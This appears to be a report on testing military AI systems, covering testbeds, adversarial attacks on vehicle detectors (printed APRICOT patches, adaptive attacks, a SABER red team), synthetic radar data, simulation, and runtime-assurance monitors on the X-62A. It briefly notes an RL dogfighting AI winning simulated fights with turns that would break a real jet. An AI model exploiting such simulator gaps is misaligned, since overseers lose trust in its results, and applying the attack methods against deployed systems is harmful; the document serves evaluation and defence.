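A software testbed is a program that runs models on test data under set conditions and records the results. Suppose the army wants to measure the recall of six vendors' vehicle-detection models in clear air and at five densities of dust. That takes 36 runs, and every retrained model adds six more. Testers who write a new script for each run will make mistakes and struggle to repeat their own work a year later.

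### The steps of a test run

The testbed has to give each model an image and get boxes back, but the vendors used different software libraries and each model returns its answers in its own format. Engineers therefore write a wrapper, a short piece of code that translates between a model and a standard interface. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes one such interface, which the Pentagon's AI office uses. It defines five kinds of component:

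- a dataset, which supplies single images with their labels and other details;
- a data loader, which groups the images into batches;
- an augmentation, which alters a batch;
- a model, which turns a batch into predictions;
- a metric, which compares the predictions with the labels.

Testers can swap any component for another of the same kind. With six models, four datasets and five metrics, they need at most 15 wrappers to run all 120 combinations.

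Software can check that a wrapper uses the right names and data types, but not that the values have the right meaning. A model built for images with colours in the order red, green, blue will still run on images stored as blue, green, red. Its recall might fall by several points, and the model would look mediocre even though the fault was in the wrapper. To guard against this, testers can ask each vendor for a few images with the correct outputs and confirm that the wrapped model reproduces them before scoring it.

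Some vendors won't hand over their models. The test harness that Virginia Tech designed for the Pentagon can query a model over a network while its owner keeps the parameters private, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center. But this sends the hidden test images outside the army's control, lets the vendor change the model between runs without telling anyone, and rules out tests that need the model's internal values. For a final comparison, the army should insist on a fixed copy of the model.

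Next, the testbed loads the dataset and checks that its fingerprint matches that of the intended version. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), warns that a team will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong the first time, and advises saving some data for later.

The testbed then applies the disturbances. If it rotates an image, it must rotate the labelled boxes too, or it will count correct detections as errors. Many disturbances use random numbers, for example to decide where the dust is thickest. Testers fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that every model gets the same dust on the same images. But a single seed gives only one pattern of dust. Suppose a model's recall under five seeds is 0.81, 0.84, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79, an average of 0.81. Another model that scored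 0.83 under one seed may be no better.

Even with fixed seeds, two runs may differ slightly. Computers round decimals, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can affect the last digits of the total, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. The difference matters only for detections very close to the confidence threshold, but testers should not expect identical scores from different machines.

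A bigger problem is that if a vendor compresses its model to fit the drone's computer, a test on a laboratory server uses a different model from the one that will fly. Testers can put the drone's own computer on a bench and send it the test images, but the testbed and the device need a way to exchange instructions and results. Cody, Li and Beling (2024), in *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning in robots, satellites and unmanned vehicles urgently needs a messaging standard for this. They propose extending ATML, which engineers already use to test electronics, so that it can also describe datasets and software dependencies.

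To compute the metrics, the testbed needs settings such as the minimum confidence and the minimum overlap between boxes. Two testbeds with different defaults will give different scores for identical outputs. The AI office warns that a team's starting metrics will not be the right ones for the system. Testers should therefore save the model's raw outputs so they can calculate a new metric without running the model again.

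Finally, the testbed logs the run and produces a report. The log should identify the exact model file, dataset version, disturbances, seeds, metric settings, software libraries and hardware. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says its interface does not yet include a standard for assembling the steps or a central place for records, so each team has to arrange its own. The report needs a run number beside every score so that readers who doubt a chart can find the settings used to produce it.

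### The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) began its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) so that each programme would not have to build its own test tools. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a software company that develops some of the JATIC tools, describes how programmes had made their own, with few guarantees that these were mature or would work together. CDAO (2022) set the aim of interoperable software for many kinds of model. By 2024 the office had identified three main problems: testers who knew too little about AI, tools that were hard to move between military computer systems, and a lack of tools for realistic operating conditions. Its wider guidance aimed to get testers without AI expertise to an "80-90% solution".

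JATIC covers only the testing of models. The office says the same model-testing tools can serve many missions and systems, while later stages of testing need knowledge of the particular field. JATIC began with image classification (naming what an image shows) and object detection (also finding where it is). Bennet (2022) reports that in November 2022 the office requested prototype tools for these two tasks and excluded language processing and systems integration, among other issues.

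The office didn't explain in its presentation why it chose images. It probably did so partly because both tasks have clear right answers and established metrics. The interface needs separate definitions of inputs, predictions and labels for each task, so starting with two tasks kept the work manageable.

These are some of the main tools:

| Tool | Use in testing a vehicle finder |
|---|---|
| MAITE | Connects models, datasets, disturbances and metrics |
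| DataEval | Finds duplicates, misleading correlations and differences between training and operational images |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Simulates realistic disturbances, such as sensor effects |
| XAITK-Saliency | Shows which parts of an image a detection depends on |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Supplies attacks and defences |
| Armory | Runs large evaluations of those attacks |
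| RealLabel | Uses models' outputs to flag possible label errors |
| Gradient | Turns results into standard presentation slides |

If testers in a competition use RealLabel with only one vendor's model to flag suspicious labels, they will correct the labeling mistakes that hurt that model's score and overlook those the model also makes. They should combine flags from all the competing models and also check a random sample of unflagged labels.

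The tools work together through MAITE. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how testers can use its disturbances as MAITE augmentations, and DataEval accepts datasets and models that follow the MAITE interface. A tester could check the images with DataEval, add haze with NRTK and score the model without converting files between steps. Older tools take more work to adapt. XAITK's *JATIC* describes how developers tried both replacing XAITK-Saliency's existing interface and adding a wrapper.

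These tools are most useful to developers who retrain their models often, because the tests can be automated. A team can connect the tools to the software that stores and trains its models, so that every new version goes through the same tests. The AI office offered a ready-made platform called RAVEN for teams without such software.

JATIC's official status in late 2026 is unclear. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved its AI office under its research and engineering chief in 2025. On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), says existing operational programmes will continue but names only two, neither of them JATIC. The office also redesigned its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about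 DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the office to publish more information, as it used to.

OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes an application that developers built to bring all the JATIC tools together and have since broadened. Analysts can use its graphical interface without knowing the separate tools. It still covers only object detection and image classification, so it can test the vehicle finder but not a language model or a complete drone.

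### Virginia Tech's harness and NIST's Dioptra

Virginia Tech's harness, which it designed for the Pentagon's operational test office, connects three things: a trained model, a test dataset and testing software. Users can supply all three. The design has seven requirements:

1. work with common programming languages over a network;
2. read common data formats;
3. split and sample datasets;
4. query trained models;
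5. calculate standard metrics;
6. run users' own testing software;
7. provide a dashboard.

The working prototype does much less. It loads a model and a dataset built with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and calculates standard metrics.

The researchers applied their approach to models that identify radio signals and to language models. For the radio work, they wrote a signal generator and measured how well datasets covered the possible combinations of frequency, bandwidth and noise. They concluded that building a harness for ordinary classifiers is a fairly straightforward engineering task. Complete systems need more research because they interact with people and other systems. Language models also need better metrics and datasets.

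NIST's Dioptra is a more finished product. According to SC Media, its open-source development began in 2022 and NIST released it in full in July 2024. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences.

The main strength of NIST's *Dioptra* platform is record-keeping. According to NIST, it automatically saves snapshots of the resources in each experiment and tracks the full history of experiments and their inputs. If a vendor disputes an earlier score, testers can retrieve the saved resources and repeat the test. NIST lists testing during acquisition among the platform's intended uses.

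| | JATIC | Virginia Tech harness | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Set of tools with a shared interface | Design and simple prototype | Working platform |
| Most useful for | Checking images and simulating disturbances | Specifying a harness for many kinds of model | Repeating and tracing experiments |
| Main limitation | Limited to two image tasks | Prototype accepts only PyTorch | Access controls still to come in release 1.1.0 |

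Without access controls, which determine which users can see which data, an army should not let rival vendors share one installation of Dioptra, and should keep restricted images on a separate one. An army can use both Dioptra and JATIC. Dioptra can import Python packages as plugins, and JATIC's tools are mostly Python packages, so a team with some programming skill could probably run those tools inside Dioptra.

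### What adversarial tests measure

An adversarial test measures how often an attacker with a stated aim, knowledge and budget can make a model fail. DARPA (2021), the Pentagon's research agency, names four kinds of attack. Evasion alters the model's input during use, poisoning alters its training data, extraction copies the model, and inference recovers information about the training data. Most tests of vehicle-detection models concern evasion, such as a pattern on a tank's roof that stops the model from detecting the tank.

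Test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test, attackers have the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an image would most increase the model's error. This is much like training, except that they adjust the image instead of the parameters. In a black-box test, they can at most send images to the model and see its answers. They might instead attack a similar model of their own and hope that the altered images also fool the target.

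Results also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. An attack might succeed on 5 percent of images after 100 tries per image and on 40 percent after 10,000. A report that the model "resisted 95 percent of attacks" would be true for 100 tries but badly misleading for 10,000. Testers also have to limit how much attackers may change, because anyone can hide a tank from a camera by covering it completely.

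In war, an enemy may be able to obtain a model's parameters, for example by copying them from the computer of a crashed drone. A military buyer should therefore ask for white-box results even if the vendor keeps the parameters secret.

### GARD and the photographed patches

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. According to DARPA (2019), defences at the time protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a better way to test them.

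DARPA's *GARD* lists the resources the programme gave other researchers, including Armory, a virtual testbed for running defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing library that the programme developed further. Google Research contributed deliberately simple defences for people to practise attacking. According to budget documents, GARD was scheduled to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Pentagon's AI office received some of the programme's tools.

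GARD also produced APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed each patch to make one of three object detectors report something that wasn't there, such as a person, an apple or a suitcase. They optimised the patterns over many simulated sizes and rotations so that the patches might still work after printing. Twenty volunteers then photographed the patches with their phones in public places.

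The table shows how often a patch fooled the detector it was meant for. The researchers first inserted the patches into images digitally, then tested the photographs. They counted detections that overlapped the patch and had a confidence above 0.30.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
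| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |

The digital and photographed tests used patches of different sizes, so printing and photographing may not account for all of the drop in success. Digital patches filled 5 to 25 percent of the image, while photographed ones generally filled about 2 percent. Among patches filling less than 10 percent of the image, those for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7 percent of digital tests and 15 percent of photographs, so size explains much of the drop for that detector. In the same size range, the rate at which patches produced any object still fell, from 80 percent in digital tests to 41 percent in photographs.

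Patches usually worked better when the attacker knew which detector they had to fool. Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused RetinaNet to report the intended object in 5 percent of photographs and SSD in none. However, patches made for SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN (14 percent) than on SSD (6 percent). Apparently, a weak detector can be easier to fool with a patch made for another detector than a stronger detector is with a patch made for it.

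APRICOT provides limited evidence about weapons because it contains no military vehicles and its patches create false objects but don't hide real ones. Any brightly coloured card might have caused some of the errors in the any-object columns, since the detectors often labelled square patches as kites or televisions.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a model to find the patches, so that a system could ignore detections caused by them. Its average precision was 0.94 under a lenient standard for overlap. A similar model trained on squares and other shapes filled with random noise did just as well, so both had probably learned to spot colourful, busy shapes. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew this could make a duller patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches to the dataset and used it to test a defence that removes patches from images.

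### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks contains only known methods, most of them devised against older defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the developer then changes the defence, testers need a new adaptive attack.

Many attacks calculate which small changes to an image increase the model's error, then repeat the calculation on the changed image. A common problem in testing is that a defence disrupts this calculation, for example by rounding the image's values so that small changes have no effect. The attack then stalls and the model passes the test, even though images that fool it still exist. An attacker can look for them in another way, such as by trying larger changes and watching the output. *On Evaluating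 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper, looked for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable and built an attack around those reasons. The attacks circumvented all thirteen defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also argues for adaptive testing, in this case of a commercial language model.

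Even with a fixed set, testers should report the worst case across attacks, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If three attacks each fool a model on a different 20 of 100 images, the model gets 80 right against any one attack but 40 against an enemy who can try all three.

Adaptive tests are expensive and hard to repeat, because they depend on the skill of the people who design the attacks. If one team spends a month on vendor A's model and another spends a week on vendor B's, B may look safer even if it is not. The army can reduce this problem by having the same team test each product for the same number of days, though the team will still learn from the first product and may do better against the second.

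A sensible arrangement is to run the fixed set on every new version of a product and reserve adaptive tests for the finalists. Whenever a new attack works, testers add it to the fixed set, give the set a new version number and retest older products so that scores stay comparable.

### SABER and complete systems

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves adversarial testing from models to complete vehicles. According to DARPA, researchers had typically tried attacks in simulations or in physical settings much more orderly than a battlefield, so the risks to fielded systems remained largely unknown. In a presentation to potential contractors, programme manager Bastian (2025) adds that most earlier academic work had ignored the full system.

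SABER funds a red team, which plays the enemy using a combination of physical objects, manipulated inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. The team will try to slow down a driverless ground vehicle in the first planned exercise and to make an autonomous drone fail its mission in the second. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much access matters.

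Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, R, with a formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the θ weights add up to 1. If an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 1 / 0.5, or 2.

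The programme's most ambitious goal is to raise R by 40 percent over the first experiment, which would mean reaching 2.8 here. The team could do that by making the same attack faster and cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further. A buyer should therefore look at the three parts separately. (For the drone, the presentation uses the mission failure rate under attack as the top half of P. A more damaging attack would then lower R, so the success rate under attack makes more sense.)

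SABER was still getting under way in 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and evaluation software and to take part in field tests.

### What a model's score can rule out

SABER's premise suggests that a model's score in a software testbed is only indirect evidence about the complete system. This is partly right. The system can do better than the model's score per image, because a model that misses a tank in one frame may find it in the next. The system can also do much worse if the camera shakes or the link fails.

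But a weak model does sometimes limit how well the system can perform. If the operator sees only the vehicles that the model marks, the system cannot succeed with any vehicle the model misses. For example, if the model finds 90 percent of the vehicles in its path, the link delivers 95 percent of those marks in time and the operator acts on 85 percent of them, the system succeeds with about 73 percent of vehicles. If the model finds only half, the system cannot exceed 50 percent, even with a perfect link and operator. This limit does not apply if the operator also watches the video. The calculation also requires the model's score to be measured per encounter, not per frame.

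Model tests can therefore justify rejecting a product if the model misses vehicles under camouflage nets in good, representative images and nothing else in the system could find them. They can also disprove a vendor's claim about accuracy under stated conditions, or show that an update has made the model worse. A successful digital attack is weaker evidence against a product because an enemy may not be able to reproduce it with paint and cloth, but it disproves any claim that the model is immune to such attacks.

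A good score rules out much less, but the army can still save a lot of money by using software tests to narrow the choice from six products to two before it pays for flights.

The testbed remains useful once flight tests begin. If a drone misses vehicles that the model found in software tests, testers can run the recorded images through the testbed. If the model finds the vehicles there, the fault is probably outside the model, perhaps in the onboard computer, the link or the screen. If the model misses them again, testers can compare the recordings with the original test images to see which condition the dataset left out.

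## Synthetic data, simulators and live ranges

Live flights give the most convincing evidence about a drone, but no army can fly enough of them. Suppose a netted vehicle in a dust storm appears on one in 200 reconnaissance flights. An army that makes 100 flights has only a 39 percent chance of recording one. Other recordings would need enemy equipment that the army doesn't own, or manoeuvres that could kill someone. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, points to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 crews over a few decades.

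Accidents also delay testing. In April 2026 a fault in a new autopilot caused a prototype combat drone, the YFQ-42A, to crash. The Air Force paused the prototype's test flights for more than six weeks, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that existing flight data are often classified. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) write that test data are scarcest early in development and that government testers may not have access to the developer's data.

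Testers fill the gaps with artificial evidence, usually starting with the cheapest kind.

| Kind of test | What it adds | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Any number of pictures of scarce vehicles and conditions | Someone has to model the vehicle, and errors in the model look like data |
| Software simulation | The system's actions change what it sees next | The air, sensors and enemy are all approximations |
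| Hardware-in-the-loop | The product's own computer, with its real delays | Runs take as long as real missions |
| Live flight of a stand-in aircraft | Real weather, vibration and radio | The stand-in handles differently from the product |
| Live trial of the product | The whole system and its crew | Few runs, high cost and some danger |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the drone's computer to a simulated world. If that computer reacts 0.3 seconds more slowly than the laboratory server did, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 6 metres further before it turns. These tests run in real time, so they can cover only 144 ten-minute missions a day, while a simulator running 100 times faster can cover 14,400. Some control software runs properly only at normal speed, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*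 (2025), so speeding it up can make the results less realistic.

The guidebook covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It recommends using simulation to complement live testing and warns against using it to replace live testing. It also suggests testing on a progression of stand-in aircraft, which can be as simple as a foam hobby plane, before risking the real product.

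### How synthetic images are made and checked

Engineers make synthetic images in two main ways. One is rendering, which means building a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, placing it on modelled ground and calculating how light or radar waves would reflect. This requires knowing the vehicle's shape and materials. The other is training a neural network on real images to generate similar ones. This needs only example images, but it adds little that the examples did not contain. One of the simulated sets compared in *X-Fake* (2024) has 2,747 radar images from a network trained on 237 real ones. If none of the 237 showed a tank with extra fuel drums, the network could not have learned what the drums look like on radar.

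Networks can also translate ordinary photographs into radar images, or the reverse, after training on matched pairs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) lists one collection of 282,384 such pairs. The radar images in that collection have a resolution of 5 metres at best, so a tank would cover a pixel or two. They may help to generate images of landscapes, but they are too coarse to tell one vehicle from another.

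Testers can quickly check a synthetic set by comparing its principal components with those of a real set. Each image is treated as a list of numbers, either pixel values or features that a network has extracted. The first principal component is the direction in which the images differ most, which might be overall brightness. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Testers plot real and synthetic images along the first few components. If the real images form a cluster where there are no synthetic ones, the simulator has failed to reproduce some feature of the real images.

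Passing this check proves little. If the first principal components account for 80 percent of the variation, the glint that distinguishes two types of tank may lie in the remaining 20 percent. The comparison also ignores labels, so swapping "tank" and "lorry" throughout the synthetic set would ruin it as a test without changing the principal components.

A more direct check is to run one model on real and synthetic images of the same scenes. Even then, matching average scores can mislead. A model might be right on 90 of 100 images in each set but make its ten errors on entirely different scenes, in which case its errors on the synthetic images would not predict any of its errors on the real ones.

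### SAMPLE and the gap between simulated and real radar

SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, makes such comparisons possible for radar. It contains about 1,300 pairs of images of ten vehicle types. Each pair consists of a real measurement and a simulation with the same radar settings and viewing angle. Some of the real measurements come from MSTAR. Researchers usually train on 806 pairs taken at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and test on 539 taken at 17 degrees.

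Each simulated image shows the same vehicle from the same angle as a real one. If a network trained on the real images does well on real test images, and an identical network trained on the simulated images does worse, the difference must come from the simulator. In 2021, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues correctly classified more than 95 percent of the real test images using networks trained only on simulated ones. They needed several techniques to reach that accuracy, including altering the training images, changing the training penalty and having several networks vote.

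This result is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The SAMPLE team used detailed records of the real vehicles to make the simulations match, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* objects that an army would seldom have such records of an enemy's vehicles. The images also cover only compass directions between 10 and 80 degrees. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the SAMPLE team also shifted the real images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one, which requires having both images.

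That paper also reports a harder test, in which the training images came from a simulator called MOCEM and differed considerably from the real vehicles. The best method reached 75 percent on real MSTAR images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports almost 88 percent after adding images from a second simulator, Salsa. MOCEM represents a vehicle as a set of reflecting points, while Salsa traces the paths of radar rays, so their errors probably differ. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 95 percent, since the test images differ, but they are likely to be closer to what an army could expect for a vehicle it knows only from photographs.

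The background is a weak point here too. SAMPLE's simulations model the ground as a uniform rough surface, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out that its brightness and graininess differ noticeably from those of real ground. The paper proposes estimating which parts of each image belong to the vehicle and which to the ground, then varying both at random during training to make the network less likely to rely on either simulated texture.

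Most of this research uses synthetic images for training. Using them for testing can also give some vendors an unfair advantage. If vendor A trained its model with the same simulator that produced the test images, the model may have learned that simulator's mistakes and score well because of them. Vendor B's model, trained on real images, may score lower even if it would perform better in the field. The army should therefore find out which simulators the vendors used, make its test images with one that none of them used, and report synthetic and real scores separately. Synthetic images are most useful for finding weaknesses, such as a sharp drop in recall at one sun angle, which the army can then check with a few real images.

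### Why a fixed dataset cannot test a system that acts

A set of recorded images can test whether a drone recognises a tank, but not its decisions about where to fly, because those decisions change what its camera would see next. Suppose the drone's software detects a track leading into a wood and turns left to follow it. If the recorded flight turned right, the next frame shows an open field instead of what the drone would have seen on the left.

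Tests on recorded data also don't show how errors accumulate. Software that makes one steering decision a second and gets 99 percent of them right will make about three mistakes in a five-minute flight. On recorded data, each mistake lowers the score by a fraction of a percent, and the next frame starts again from a sensible position. In the air, one mistake may take the drone behind a ridge, where it loses sight of the tank and loses its radio link.

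A simulator solves this by letting the software's commands affect what the sensors detect next. Many times a second, the simulator calculates what the sensors would detect, passes that to the software, moves the drone as the software commands, and moves everyone else. The Department of Defense recommends using the actual flight software where practical, which may mean negotiating access to it in the contract. It also recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls for common, validated simulation tools across the Pentagon, perhaps with shared models of terrain and adversaries, so that each programme does not build its own.

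Testers can mix simulated and real elements. In the Pentagon's vocabulary, a virtual simulation has real people operating simulated equipment, and a constructive one has simulated people operating simulated equipment. Live-virtual-constructive testing joins either or both to real equipment. For example, a real drone might fly over empty desert while a computer feeds it the positions of twenty simulated enemy vehicles. Testers don't have to supply the vehicles or risk a collision with them, but the vehicles don't appear in the drone's camera images, so the test can't measure whether the drone would recognize them. Connecting the parts also takes care. Popular simulation engines handle rotations differently, for example, so a mistake could leave a vehicle facing the wrong way.

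### Generating scenarios and searching for failures

To generate scenarios, testers give a program a range for each condition, such as wind from 0 to 15 metres a second, and rules for how other vehicles and people behave. The program then draws thousands of random combinations. This method is good for estimating average performance but slow at finding rare failures.

A search program finds failures faster by learning from near misses. When testing whether two drones collide, it records the closest distance between them. If that distance falls from 40 metres to 25 when the wind rises, the program increases the wind further, then varies the approach angle, and keeps the changes that bring the drones closer together. If it recorded only passes and failures, both runs would count as passes, and the results wouldn't show that more wind had brought the drones closer.

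If 300 of 1,000 runs in such a search end in collision, testers can't conclude that 30 percent of missions will, because the program deliberately looked for conditions where collisions were likely. To estimate a rate, testers need fresh random runs in the dangerous region. If 15 percent of those runs end in collision and 2 percent of missions enter the region, it contributes 0.15 × 0.02, or 0.3 percentage points, to the overall collision rate. Simulator faults may also cause some of the collisions, so testers should repeat the worst cases in a more faithful simulator before they ask a vendor to fix anything.

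### Cutting links and removing vehicles

Scenarios for testing resilience include a scripted disruption, such as a lost data link, jammed satellite navigation or a missing drone. Simulation lets testers vary the timing cheaply. A ten-second link failure may do no harm during the outward flight but might ruin the mission if it happens while the drone is handing a target to its operator. The script should also include partial failures, because software that switches to working on its own when a link is dead may keep waiting when the link delivers one message in three.

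Testers can measure how well a team reorganises by removing a vehicle during a task. Suppose four drones can together search 60 square kilometres in an hour, and testers remove one after 20 minutes. The other three have 40 square kilometres left to search and can cover only 0.75 square kilometres a minute, so they can't finish before minute 73. If they finish at minute 80, 13 of the 20 extra minutes are due to the loss of the drone, and seven are due to the software redistributing the work slowly. If the team never redistributes the work, 10 square kilometres remain unsearched.

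The same disruptions are harder to stage in live trials. Jamming can affect civilian aircraft and phones, so testers often feed interference into the drone's receiver through a cable or use software to discard the drone's messages. They can simulate the loss of a drone by ordering it to fly home. A few trials with real jamming, on a range that allows it, are still useful because tests by cable leave out the effects of the antenna and its position on the airframe.

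### Cyber ranges

AI that works on computer networks can be tested on a cyber range, an isolated network with simulated users and attacks, where mistakes do no damage outside. In *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) tested a network sensor on the Pentagon's Persistent Cyber Training Environment during Cyber Yankee 2025, a two-week National Guard exercise. The exercise had more than 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual machines (simulated computers). Four defending teams of 25 to 30 people each had around 200 of the machines, all with a few deliberate weaknesses to give the attackers a start.

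The sensor records network traffic and compresses it into a form that AI can analyse. It reduced about 20 megabytes an hour to about 6 kilobytes, and it kept up using 4 gigabytes of memory instead of the recommended 32. The exercise also showed that the sensor relied on other network equipment for copies of the traffic and received nothing when that equipment had problems.

The trial tested how the sensor fits into a busy network and how people react to it. One participant, for example, realised that such small files could be sent over slow satellite links. The sensor ran alongside the exercise in the area where attackers try out their methods, and the trial did not measure how many attacks an AI could detect from the sensor's output. Measuring that would require a record of every attack, which a cyber range can supply because the organisers control the attackers. It would also require several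 exercises, because one attacking team has a limited range of habits.

### Runtime assurance

Testers can make both simulation and live trials safer with runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over when the AI is about to do something dangerous. The difficult part is deciding when to act. Take a quadcopter that must not cross a boundary. It flies at speed v, the monitor needs time t to react, and the quadcopter can brake at a rate a. The distance it needs to stop is:

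distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

An aircraft travelling at 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, needs 15 + 150 = 165 metres to stop. If satellite navigation can be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor must step in when 175 metres remain. Engineers can check this calculation for every permitted speed, but they can't do the same for the behaviour of the neural network flying the aircraft. A monitor that intervenes much too early is safe but spoils missions, so testers should count needless interventions as well as missed ones.

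Aeroplanes can't stop in mid-air, which makes the calculation harder. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter that continually predicts where a safe backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and alters the AI's commands only when that manoeuvre is about to become unavailable. The researchers tried such a filter on a simulation of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a neural network at the controls. The simulated aircraft stayed within its limits after they tuned the filter's settings, but because they tuned it on the simulation, runs in new scenarios would be stronger evidence.

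*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports real flights in September 2024 of a filter called Guardrails on the same type of aircraft. A human pilot flew and at times deliberately tried to break the limits, while the filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points. Even if the tests were independent, this would show only that the failure rate is probably below 19 percent. A human pilot may also push against the limits differently from a neural network, which can change its commands many times a second.

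According to The Air Current, the X-62A also has "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment and then slowly improve. Because of the trips, the school could rate its AI flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

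### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The AI that flew the X-62A began in a simulator. DARPA first held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated one-on-one dogfighting contest, for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the entries ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything, and that eight teams reached the final stage. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), an AI went undefeated against a military pilot.

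These systems learn by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards for good results. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account of its own work, describes software that fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly strong opponents. Shield AI then tested the software with real aircraft hardware and in supervised flights. (The company abbreviates hardware-in-the-loop as HITL, which means human-in-the-loop in the Pentagon's autonomy guidebook.) Before flying, the software was expected to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive.

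An AI trained with rewards in a simulator can learn only from what the simulator contains. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The AI kept beating human pilots in them, but it might have won some of those fights with turns that would break a real jet. Engineers added structural limits before the first flights.

Those took place in early December 2022, when developers loaded their software into the X-62A and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Engineers could switch from one developer's software to another's in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, Edwards Air Force Base reports.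 In one four-week period they changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million parameters in each AI, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). They often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or in the air, Aerospace America reports.

In the final flights, in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The results are classified, so the public evidence is mainly about how safely the AI flew rather than how well it fought.

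Two safety pilots were on board, and officials said that they never had to take control from the AI. This doesn't show that the AI stayed clear of every limit, because the safety trips can disconnect it without a pilot's decision. A test report should count both pilot takeovers and automatic disconnections. The record is also short, at 21 flights. If these had been independent trials of one unchanged system, they would show that the rate of takeovers is probably below 13 percent per flight, but the team changed nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight on average.

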